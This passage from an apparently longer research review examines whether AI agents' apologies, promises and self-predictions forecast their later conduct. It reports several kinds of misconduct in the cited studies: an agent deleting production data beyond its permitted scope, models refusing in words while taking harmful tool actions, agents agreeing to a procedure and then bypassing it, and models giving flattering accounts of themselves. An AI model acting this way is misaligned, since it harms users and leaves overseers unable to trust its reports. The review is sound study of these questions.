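These are associations, because the experimenters did not randomly assign which agents would apologise. In most games the prompt also described an invented earlier round, including who had apologised after it. After its own defection, Claude apologised in roughly 70% of runs if both players had apologised after the invented round, but in 23% if only Claude had. A friendly history might make both an apology and cooperation more likely. Part of the 3.9 would then come from the history, which an observer could read in the prompt. The history can't explain all of it, since Claude's apologies also went with more cooperation in games without an earlier round.

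The agent could also see its own apology when it chose its next move, so the apology may have influenced the move as well as predicted it. The figures don't separate influence from prediction, or show what an agent would do in a new session without the apology. They cover only one further move. Each agent had only read that it defected in the first round and had not actually done so.

Some apparent breaches of promise came from confusion about the game. In the prompts, Option A meant defection and Option B meant cooperation. In one run Claude proposed that both players choose B, then chose A, which broke its promise. In another it proposed that both "cooperate" by choosing A, then chose A, so it defected while keeping its promise as worded. An agent that promises to touch only test data could similarly touch other data while trying to keep its word, if it is wrong about which data are test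 data. The PocketOS agent made roughly that mistake when it assumed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment.

#### Paying for the apology

The theory of costly apologies predicts that an offender who gives something up will behave better afterwards than one who only talks. In the remaining 480 games, an agent that apologised could take over some of its opponent's penalty points. Each model played 30 games for each version of the first round.

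After defecting, Gemini paid in 8 games and apologised without paying in 22. It cooperated next in all 30, so payment did not help predict its own conduct. Its opponent, however, cooperated in all 8 paid games but only 4 of the 22 unpaid ones. GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of its 30 games and cooperated in all 29, leaving only one unpaid game for comparison.

Claude paid in 14 games and then cooperated in 5 of them. In the 16 games where it didn't pay, it cooperated in at least 9, because both players cooperated in 9. If anything, Claude cooperated less often after paying, though with so few games this may be chance. Mistral paid every time it had defected. It then cooperated in 18 of 30 games after defecting alone, and in 9 of 30 after both players had defected.

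The payments may have failed as signals because the agents lost nothing that mattered by making them. The game ended after the next move, and the transferred points did not count towards any later result. Nothing suggests that a penalty point in a prompt matters to a model the way money matters to a person.

### A kept promise and an informative one

How often agents keep a promise is easy to confuse with whether the promise should change anyone's forecast of what they will do. Claude's apologies in the game were less reliable than GPT-5.5's, since more of them preceded another defection, but they were more informative, because Claude behaved differently when it did not apologize.

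In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of promises that agents usually keep but that don't help predict what the agents will do. They tested GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three open-weight models (anyone can download their weights). At the start of each run, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a multiple-choice decision from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its answer. In some runs the scenario added pressure, such as an urgent deadline or a manager's demand. Another model rated the strength of the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent's final choice complied with the rules.

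All 5,760 runs opened with a commitment rated 4 or 5. In the standard set-up, GLM still ended with a choice that broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. Kang and colleagues use "say-do gap" for the difference between what an agent says it will do and what it does. Here the gap equals the violation rate, because the agents made a commitment in every run.

The agents kept their promises at least 93% of the time. But they made equally strong promises at the start of runs that ended well and runs that ended badly, so the likelihood ratio is 1. GLM broke the rules in roughly 30 of its 480 standard runs, and no one could have picked out those runs from the opening promises alone.

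The standard set-up gave each agent a description of itself as a compliance-minded assistant, along with notes about three occasions on which it had resisted pressure. Without this material, Gemma's violation rate was three times as high, at 8.8%, but it still voiced strong commitment every time, so an operator who checked the agent by asking about its principles would have missed the difference.

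A finer measure of commitment might predict compliance better. The average ratings were 4.90 for GLM, 4.94 for DeepSeek and 4.98 for Gemma, and compliance rose in the same order. This is weak evidence, because three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. Kang and colleagues asked a generic question before anything had gone wrong. They did not try asking about the particular rule at stake, which might draw more varied answers.

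The high rate of kept promises is still useful to users as a fact about the model, and anyone who has measured it can use it without asking the agent for a promise.

### Different statements, different gaps

Agents almost always do what they have just said they are about to do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) had models play poker and write down each decision, such as "call" or "raise", before submitting it. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a different move in 0.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8%.

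Wang also shows how easily a study can exaggerate the gap. When a simple program looked for the decision in the model's free-form reasoning instead of in a labelled line, the measured mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The reasoning often mentioned several possible moves, and the program picked the wrong one. Similar errors could affect any study that infers an agent's promises from its prose.

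However, a stated move is a narrow promise about one action, which the agent takes immediately. An apology after a deletion more often commits the agent to a rule, and Wang found much worse results for rules. In a further test, Haiku had to estimate its chance of winning, restate a betting rule and then decide. In about 11% of decisions, it estimated reasonably and restated the rule correctly, then chose a move the rule did not allow. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% in a separate run. If a model can break a rule one line after restating it correctly, the PocketOS agent's accurate recital of its rules is weak evidence that it will follow them.

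A model's words and actions can conflict within a single response. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as one to show only male job candidates, and tools that could carry them out. In 8.57% of the responses that used a tool to do something substantive, the model refused or objected on ethical grounds but also took the harmful action.

That percentage covers only about 1,440 responses, or 0.7% of the 194,400 trials, because most trials involved no substantive tool use. A language model labelled the responses, and when one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only two-thirds of its labels of this kind were correct. The frequency is therefore uncertain, but such cases do occur, and a user who read only the text would mistake some harmful actions for refusals.

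### Agreeing to a procedure and bypassing it

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports the largest gap in this literature between what models say and what they do. Shin gave models 50 files to check and measured whether they opened the files one at a time or used a tool that processed them in a batch. With the default wording, six models opened none of the files individually in any of 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open the files one at a time and then bypassed that procedure.

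The result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Shin summarises the default prompt only as "check these files". When the prompt also explicitly told the models not to read in batches, four of the six reached at least 90% compliance, but GPT-4o stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 70B reached only 10%. Mentioning a deadline raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from 0% to 100%. A deadline does not specify how to read the files, so the default result may partly reflect how the models interpreted a loose request, as well as how readily they break promises.

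Compliance also varied with the task, averaging 4% when agents had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document and 97% when they had to record a reason for each decision. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations but not the order in which an agent does things. An agent's promise to follow a procedure was therefore much more reliable for some procedures than for others.

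In another experiment, Shin removed the batch tool from three models, and the average share of files they opened individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%. This favours the change view, since removing the tool changed the models' behaviour when their agreement had not. However, an agent without the batch tool can still leave most of the files unread, as Llama did.

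Shin's correction experiment comes closest to the exchange between a user and an agent that has just made a mistake. One corrective prompt mid-session brought the agent back to the procedure in all 30 sessions with the default wording. In such a session a user may well see an error, an apology, a promise and then good conduct, and give the promise some of the credit, but the user's correction alone may have caused the improvement. Shin did not compare agents that apologised with agents that simply resumed the task, and the test covered only the rest of the session.

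#### Can text ever reveal the gap?

Shin goes further and argues that no human or machine could ever detect the gap from text alone, but the theorem Shin offers in support proves much less.

Suppose that agents that promise to follow a procedure do so 80% of the time, and agents that don't promise do so 30% of the time. If we score compliance as 1 and non-compliance as 0, the best forecast from the text is 0.8 for an agent that promised and 0.3 for one that didn't. If an agent that promised complies, the forecast was too low by 0.2, and if it doesn't, the forecast was too high by 0.8. Shin defines the compliance gap as this leftover error and proves that the text contains no information about it. The theorem covers only the error that remains after a reader has used all the information in the text, so a promise can still improve the forecast, as it does here.

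The proof also assumes that the leftover errors follow the same distribution regardless of the text. The example violates this assumption, since the errors are 0.2 or −0.8 for agents that promised and 0.7 or −0.3 for the others. When the outcome is yes-or-no and the text doesn't fully determine it, the assumption holds only if the forecast is the same for every text. That would mean promises are uninformative, which is the point in dispute.

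Shin's own data suggest that the text contained some information. Six language models, reading only the text of 29 sessions, classified 40% to 53% of them correctly on average, with a best result of 60%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories. Human readers did worse than guessing on the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. The majority of a group of nine recognised none of them, the same score a group would get by suspecting every session. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude's choice to apologise also helped to predict its next move.

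The evidence supports a weaker version of Shin's conclusion, that anyone who can read the tool logs has little reason to rely on the agent's text to learn what it did. A program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time. The exact rates are less certain, because Shin is the sole author and the six models date from 2024 and 2025. The 0% figure in particular needs a new test before anyone applies it to current agents.

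### Promises that the agent did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models went against what they had publicly announced in 56.6% of cases. The models played six games in groups of three to five. In one game, players choose how many fish to take from a shared lake, and the fish population collapses if they take too many. When choosing its actual move, each model had its own announcement and the other players' announcements in its prompt.

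The overall deviation rate of 56.6% is lower than the 67% expected from a model that ignored its announcements. Shi and colleagues paired every situation with every announcement the model could have made, so such a model would contradict its announcement half the time in a game with two possible moves and five times out of six, or 83%, in a game with six. There were three games of each kind, which gives the 67% average. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly 50% in the two-move games and 83% in the six-move games. The lower overall rate suggests that the announcements made most models slightly more likely to choose the announced move. One small model, Qwen3-30B, deviated in only 29.4% of cases.

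Promises can also help predict what an agent will do if it consistently breaks them. In a game where players choose whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them turn up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced in every situation with three or four players. An observer who knew this could have predicted each of those moves from the announcement. GPT-5-mini did what it announced half the time in the same game, so its announcements were probably no help in predicting its moves.

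The main difficulty in applying these results to apologies is that the models didn't choose to make the announcements. Shi and colleagues assigned them so that every model would face the same situations, and told the models to maximise their own payout. A model may have treated "you publicly announced" as a minor detail in a puzzle about points. The models' written reasoning fits this reading. For most models, the majority of deviations came with little or no sign that the model had noticed it was going back on an announcement.

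Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they made themselves. That is plausible, but their experiment can't show it because it assigned the promises. The weak-evidence view depends on a model's words and actions having a common cause, and assigning the promise removes that cause. The experiment measures how much a promise influences a model just by being in its context, and in these games the influence was mostly small.

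The study by Ufeoshi and colleagues has the opposite problem, because its agents chose their own apologies but always saw them again before the next move. An experiment could avoid both problems by letting agents write their own promises and then deleting them from the context in a random half of the runs.

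## Whether a model can say what it would do

An agent that writes "I would ask first next time" or "I would do it again" may be right without knowing anything particular about itself. An agent that predicts it won't delete any files while adding up a column of numbers will almost certainly be right, but so would anyone else who predicted it. A model has self-knowledge here if it can predict its own rate of some behaviour more accurately than an outsider with the same information could. A model without that advantage may still make good forecasts, but a user could get equally good ones by showing the log to a different model.

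### Early evidence for self-knowledge

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and two older models, all long since superseded. They asked a model about a reply without letting it write the reply. For example, they asked what the second character of its continuation would be if it had to continue a certain sentence. They then gave it the sentence to continue in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was right.

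At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. After this, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own replies 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training data didn't close the gap.

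Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself in the training data. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%. The researchers suggest that a model may work out its reply internally and then report a property of that reply, a process they call self-simulation.

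Self-simulation would also explain where the models lost their advantage. When asked about long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to an agent's promise. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. An agent's deletion usually comes after a long series of commands and results, so predicting it is probably more like predicting a detail of a story than the second character of a reply.

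*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raised two objections to this work. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed much sign of introspection, and the experiment did not control for how similar the two models' internal predictions were. The first objection matters more here because a result from specially trained models may not apply to the agents people use.

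Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models to behave in a certain way, such as making risky choices, and then asked them about it. The models could describe the behaviour although nobody had trained them to do so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later produced the same ability with a very small addition to a model's weights, and found that it was specific to one domain. So a model that can report a tendency to make risky choices may be unable to report a habit of skipping checks.

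#### Looking inside the model

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can report on their own activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capitals, and added them to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

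Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles an agent disowning an action. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. A model's "I didn't mean to do that" can therefore depend on its activations from before the reply, although Lindsey calls this introspective ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

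Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 54% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that these models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot reliably identify it. Macar and Yang found that the ability to detect injections is absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so training can evidently give a model some access to its own internal states.

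However, these experiments concern a model's state at one moment. A model could report that state accurately and still be unable to predict how often it would repeat an error over many runs.

#### Preferences and actions

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing conduct. The researchers asked five frontier models to choose between pairs of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the same models which recipient a user should support. The models' stated preferences correlated with their advice at 0.94 to 0.98, and the models refused more often to advise on recipients they preferred less.

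The models' earlier answers about which charity they preferred were not in their context when they gave advice, so those answers could not have influenced it. This is good evidence that the answers and the advice had a common cause, which the weak-evidence view depends on. But asking a model which charity it prefers is nearly the same as asking which one it recommends.

The link between preferences and behaviour was much weaker when Slama and colleagues told the models that good work would earn money for a recipient. On reading questions, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, with a difference of less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred. One model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear pattern. Slama and colleagues detected no effect on longer agent tasks, though the test was too small to rule out a modest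 one. Consistent preferences are not enough to establish a link with behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, but it still reports a gap between preferences and behaviour.

### The same question about AI agents in general

A model's statements about itself can match its behaviour even if it has no information specific to itself. If most AI assistants behave similarly, a good general description of assistants will fit any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models questions about themselves and then the same questions about AI agents in general.

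Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user's objections, choosing wrong answers to earn points, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's policy, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

Each evaluation had several conditions. In the test of giving in to objections, the conditions were academic subjects, and the model had to predict how often it would drop a correct answer in each subject after the user insisted on a different one. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. If a model gave the same prediction for every condition, they scored it as 0, because it had not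 distinguished the risky conditions from the safe ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0 on this test because it predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

| Who or what the question was about | Information provided | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
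| The model itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model, with a separate analyst answering | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| Capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each answering about itself | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Nobody asked; other models' measured behaviour | Not applicable | +0.53 |

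Suppose a model sorts its conditions into a riskier half and a safer half. With a correlation of 0.04, it would put roughly 52% of them in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. With a correlation of 0.24, it would get roughly 62% right.

Showing models the exact items helped, but asking about their own behaviour did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. The +0.35 needs more caution because it uses the average of several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the answers described other models almost as well as the one that gave them.

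Models would have no chance to show self-knowledge if they all behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's reliably measured variation was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 56%. The measured share was about 4% for factual accuracy and about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. The airline test therefore left much for self-knowledge to predict, yet models' direct self-reports had a correlation of only +0.01 with their behaviour. Showing models the opening of each task raised the correlation to +0.11. However, that test had only seven conditions per model, and the opening doesn't reveal how a long conversation will go.

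The evidence doesn't quite rule out individual self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, predictions from the exact items still correlated at +0.12 with what was left (95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20). Direct self-report correlated at +0.04, with an interval that included zero. The +0.12 might reflect a little self-knowledge, or just a good reading of the items.

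Given the same record, the separate analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did. After an incident, a user who wants a forecast could therefore give the agent's log to a different model, probably without losing accuracy. Running the agent on newly written, similar scenarios was not a reliable way to forecast its behaviour, with an average correlation of +0.14.

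#### The flattering shift

Models consistently predicted better behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, so they were not simply giving low numbers.

The shift is the difference between two answers, so it doesn't show which one is closer to the truth. In the scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts, the models' predictions were on average 33 points too low for themselves and 17 points too low for agents in general. But on choosing wrong answers for points, their predictions were 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, their predictions were on average 19 points too low for themselves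 and 7 points too low for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so the exact size of the shift is less certain than their main findings.

When the question asked what "you" would do, 72% of the answers were exactly zero. Changing only the subject of the final question to a typical AI agent lowered the figure to 49%. This suggests that the shift occurs because models often answer "would you?" with a rule ("I would not") and a question about agents in general with an estimate of frequency. An agent that writes "I would never delete data without asking" may likewise be stating what an assistant ought to do, and someone who reads it as a forecast will be too optimistic.

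#### Larger models and extra training

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that larger models predict their own behavior better. They compared six small and medium-sized models with three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher in the frontier models, but the confidence interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. The comparison used only four evaluations because several frontier models never misbehaved in the agent scenarios, which left no variation to predict. The data come from June to August 2026, and later models may differ.

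Training a model on its own record seems a more direct solution. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, training each to predict its tendency to answer "yes" more readily than "no". All four became much better at it, but the training also changed the tendency, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Gemma.

This happens because the same weights produce both the self-description and the behaviour. Suppose a model says yes 83% of the time, and a developer trains it to report 83%. If the training also lowers the actual rate to 70%, the report is already out of date. The developer can measure the new rate and train again, but that may change the behaviour again. The report is correct only if the process reaches a fixed point, where training the model to report its current behaviour no longer changes that behaviour.

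Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. It raised Llama's accuracy in predicting single replies from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reports about broader behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report information about a single reply because the computation that produces the reply already contains it, whereas no single computation contains a rate over many situations. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits their results. A promise about future conduct concerns that kind of rate.

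### Self-reports about everyday habits

Models might give poor answers about misconduct because they have learned to deny it. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked about more ordinary behaviour. They ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, with another model playing the user, and classified each model's behaviour on 23 points, including when it asks questions, whether it checks its work after criticism, and how it frames a correction.

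The agents had stable habits, so there was something for a model to know about itself. In 80% of cases, the researchers could match a profile based on only 10% of the tasks to the same model's profile from the remaining tasks.

They then asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options in random order. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the 23 habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, matching on 16 of the 23 (69.6%). Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on 8 (34.8%), about the same as guessing.

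Even the better scores don't establish self-knowledge, because a model could beat random guessing by describing what most AI assistants do. Song and colleagues did not ask the models about assistants in general, so their figures can't show whether the models were relying on self-knowledge or on that general knowledge. They also compared only the most common behaviour. A model that correctly says it usually rechecks its work might do so in 55% of tasks or in 99%, and the difference matters to a user deciding whether to trust it with a database.

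### "I would do it again"

An agent's prediction that it would repeat an error should not be very surprising to the user, though it is more striking than a promise not to. If nobody has changed the agent's weights, context, tools or permissions, it is as likely to make the error as it was before, and the first error is evidence that this likelihood may be high.

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 hypothetical situations. In 900 of them it errs 1% of the time, and in the other 100 it errs 50% of the time. On the first attempt it makes about 59 errors, 9 in the safer group and 50 in the riskier one, so its overall error rate is 5.9%. If it faces those 59 situations again, it will err in about 25 of them, or 43%. Knowing that the agent erred in a situation therefore raises the expected risk there from 5.9% to 43%, before considering anything it wrote about the mistake.

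When nothing has changed since an error, "I would do it again" is close to the default expectation, so a promise not to repeat the error needs support. A rare error may well not happen on the next attempt anyway. The main exception is the rest of the same session, where the record of the error is in the agent's context and could lower the risk.

There are at least three ways to read an agent's statement that it would repeat an error. One is as a calibrated forecast, meaning that among many agents that put their risk at 70%, about 70% would repeat the error. An agent that has just erred has some of the information it needs for such a forecast, since its context contains the exact situation and the result of one attempt. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, both the exact items and past results improved predictions. But other models could use that information at least as well, and readers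 can't tell from a bare "I would do it again" whether the risk is 20% or 90%.

The agent could also be agreeing with a leading question such as "You'd do exactly the same thing tomorrow, wouldn't you?", since models often give way to a user who presses them. Wording can have a very large effect even without pressure. Given only a general description of the situation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose wrong answers for points 75% of the time on average. When the question explained how the test worked and named the behaviour, its average prediction fell to 0%, although its actual tendency to do it was the same in both cases.

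Or the statement could express a general belief about AI systems. Models are trained on a lot of text saying that a chatbot doesn't learn from a conversation and will forget it afterwards. An agent can apply this to itself and conclude that it would repeat the error. Even if this reasoning is sound, it applies equally to reliable and careless agents, so it doesn't help a user tell them apart. Blandfort and Pawar's results make this explanation more plausible than a calibrated forecast, at least when the agent has only a general description to go on.

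A user could separate these readings with a few extra questions and some repeated runs:

| Reading | If the user asks the opposite leading question | If a different model reads the same log | If someone measures recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecast from self-knowledge | The answer stays the same | It predicts less accurately | Agents that expect to repeat the error do so more often |
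| Agreement with the user | The answer reverses | It may reverse in the same way | The answer depends on the question, not the agent |
| General belief about AI | The answer stays the same | It gives much the same answer | Careful and careless agents give the same answer |

#### Whether an admission deserves more weight than a denial

Models tend to describe themselves too favourably, which can be a reason to trust their unfavourable statements more, as people do when a witness says something that damages their own case. This reasoning works for agents only if those that will repeat the error differ internally from those that won't.

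An agent's bias toward flattering answers about itself can make its admission that it would repeat an error much stronger evidence, and its denial weaker evidence. Suppose some internal signal averages 1 in agents that will repeat the error and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and an agent admits it would repeat the error when the signal is above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, 69% of repeaters and 31% of the others make the admission, so repeaters are about 2.2 times as likely to make it. If the bias raises the threshold to 2, only 16% of repeaters and 2.3% of the others make it, so repeaters are about 7 times as likely to do so. A denial is then weak evidence because nearly every agent gives one, and non-repeaters are only 1.2 times as likely as repeaters to deny that they would repeat the error.

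But if the signal has the same average in both groups, repeaters and non-repeaters admit equally often, whatever the threshold. A flattering bias then makes admissions rare without making them informative. The correlation of +0.04 for direct self-report suggests the signal is weak or absent when a model is given only a general description of the situation.

Pushing models to admit more also produced little evidence that they can say what they would do. Blandfort and Pawar tried to get past flat denials with slang, a reminder that models do such things all the time, and other approaches. With one such prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's predictions about misuse under pressure reached a correlation of about +0.47 with its behaviour. Other models gave flat denials or noise in response to the same prompt, and across the variants, pushing for more admissions consistently lowered the correlation. In the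 test of giving in to objections, some models rated themselves strongest on the subjects where they gave in most.

The bias may also change direction after an error. Blandfort and Pawar asked neutral questions about hypothetical conduct, but an agent answering an angry user who has just lost a database may have learned that severe self-criticism is the most acceptable reply. "I would do it again" might then be part of a confession that satisfies the user, rather than an admission that goes against the agent's usual bias.

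To learn how much weight to give an admission, researchers would need to collect many errors and ask each agent, in neutral words, how likely it was to make the same error again. They would then return the agent to the point before the error, without its answer in the context, and measure how often it repeated the error. Comparing how often the error recurred after admissions and after denials would give the likelihood ratio for each. Asking a different model the same questions, with the same log, would show whether the agent's answers added anything that another model couldn't infer from the log.

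Such a study would have to be large, because admissions may be rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, only 44 would write "I would do it again". Of those, 68% would repeat the error, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 100 agents, only about four would write it, which is far too few for a useful estimate.

Blandfort and Pawar have released the models' predictions and the measured rates of misconduct, so anyone can check without new experiments whether models misbehaved more in conditions where they predicted some misconduct than where they predicted none.

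## Whether a promise reaches the next task

An agent that cannot predict its own behaviour might still keep a promise, but only if the promise is in its context when it next faces the choice. This requires either that the session is still running or that the software has loaded the promise from saved memory.

### In the same session and in a new one

Kocielnik and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a model's statement is still in context when it acts. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about what they intended to do in a task, then gave them the task. In one arrangement, the task followed in the same conversation, so the model could see its answers when it acted. In the other, the task came in a new conversation. The researchers did not tell the models to act consistently in either part.

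The model did four tasks. In a card game, it chose how many cards to turn over, at the risk of a penalty. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had it answer a moral dilemma, showed it a conflicting opinion and asked again. To measure honesty, they asked it factual questions and checked how well its stated confidence matched its answers. In the fourth task, they tested for stereotyped word associations.

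Each model did every task under 54 combinations of settings, such as sampling randomness and the wording of its standing instructions. The first two columns of figures show whether a model followed an intention more closely in runs where it had stated that intention more strongly. The last column compares the behaviour itself between the two arrangements.

| Task | Intention and behaviour, same session | Intention and behaviour, separate sessions | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
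|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

Within one session, the correlation averaged +0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the 0.47 that meta-analyses report for people's intentions. Under the half-and-half assumption used earlier for people, a correlation of 0.40 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would lower a 30% risk to 16%. Including the implicit-bias task lowers the average to +0.25.

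The link for sycophancy disappeared in separate sessions, but most of the link for honesty remained. The link in the card game was weak whether or not the sessions were separate.

Sycophancy looks like a case of context priming, where a model acts in line with its words because they are still in its context. The models answered the questionnaire similarly in both arrangements, with a correlation of +0.59, but their behaviour changed. In Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, it almost reversed once the questionnaire was gone, with correlations of about −0.9 between the two arrangements. For honesty, something more stable seems to shape both what a model says and what it does, which is the common cause that the weak-evidence view depends on.

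The text of the questions may have primed the model as much as its own answers did. The questionnaire described a policy, such as deferring to others when uncertain, and Kocielnik and colleagues report that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. If the questions had this effect, the agent's promise would add little to a rule that the user typed, as the change view predicts.

In the implicit-bias study, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes went on to give more stereotyped answers in both arrangements. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training shaped what the models say about bias more than it shaped their associations. It seems, then, that a common cause can produce a stable link in which stronger stated intentions accompany worse conduct, so a user would be mistaken to assume that earnest statements are at worst uninformative.

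Models also differed widely. With the tasks pooled, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +0.75 in one session and +0.65 in separate sessions. Qwen3 235B scored almost as high in one session, at +0.72, but fell to −0.14 in separate sessions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53 even with its answers in view, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had said. Only Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across sessions. A user who saw an agent keep its word within one session could not have told from that whether it would keep its word in the next.

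The researchers also gave each model 30 different personas, because the other nine models may have had no stable character to express in both conversations when only technical settings varied between runs. With personas, the models' descriptions of themselves generally became more consistent between sessions, but none of the nine developed a reliable link between those descriptions and its behaviour. An operator who tells an agent that it is a meticulous engineer may therefore get more meticulous promises but no improvement in the work.

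These were short tasks without tools, and the models had not just made a mistake, so we can only guess whether a promise to ask before deleting files more closely resembles the honesty result or the sycophancy result. Sycophancy seems the closer match, because an agent usually breaks such a promise under pressure from something in its context, such as a recurring error.

### When the failed command is still in view

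For the rest of the session, the agent's context contains both the promise and a record of the error. In very small models, that record can hurt rather than help, even though it shows the agent what went wrong.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely six models were to repeat a failed tool call. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than any commercial agent. Among four candidate calls, the failed one had an average probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the call and its error message had entered the context. When the software always chose the most likely next piece of text, the models wrote that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

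Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. This splits the change into two parts:

change in log-probability of the failed call = effect of seeing the call + effect of learning that it failed

The failed call's log probability (natural log) rose by about 17.4 on average, and seeing the call accounted for 14.5 of that, or 83%. Language models readily copy sequences already in their context, and here the copying outweighed anything the models took from the error message. In tool calling, the message raised the probability of a repeat slightly further, perhaps because it named the tool again. In a second test, on repairing programs, the message slightly lowered that probability, so the models were not simply failing to read errors. The correct call also became more likely, because it shared most of its text with the failed one, but its log probability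 rose much less.

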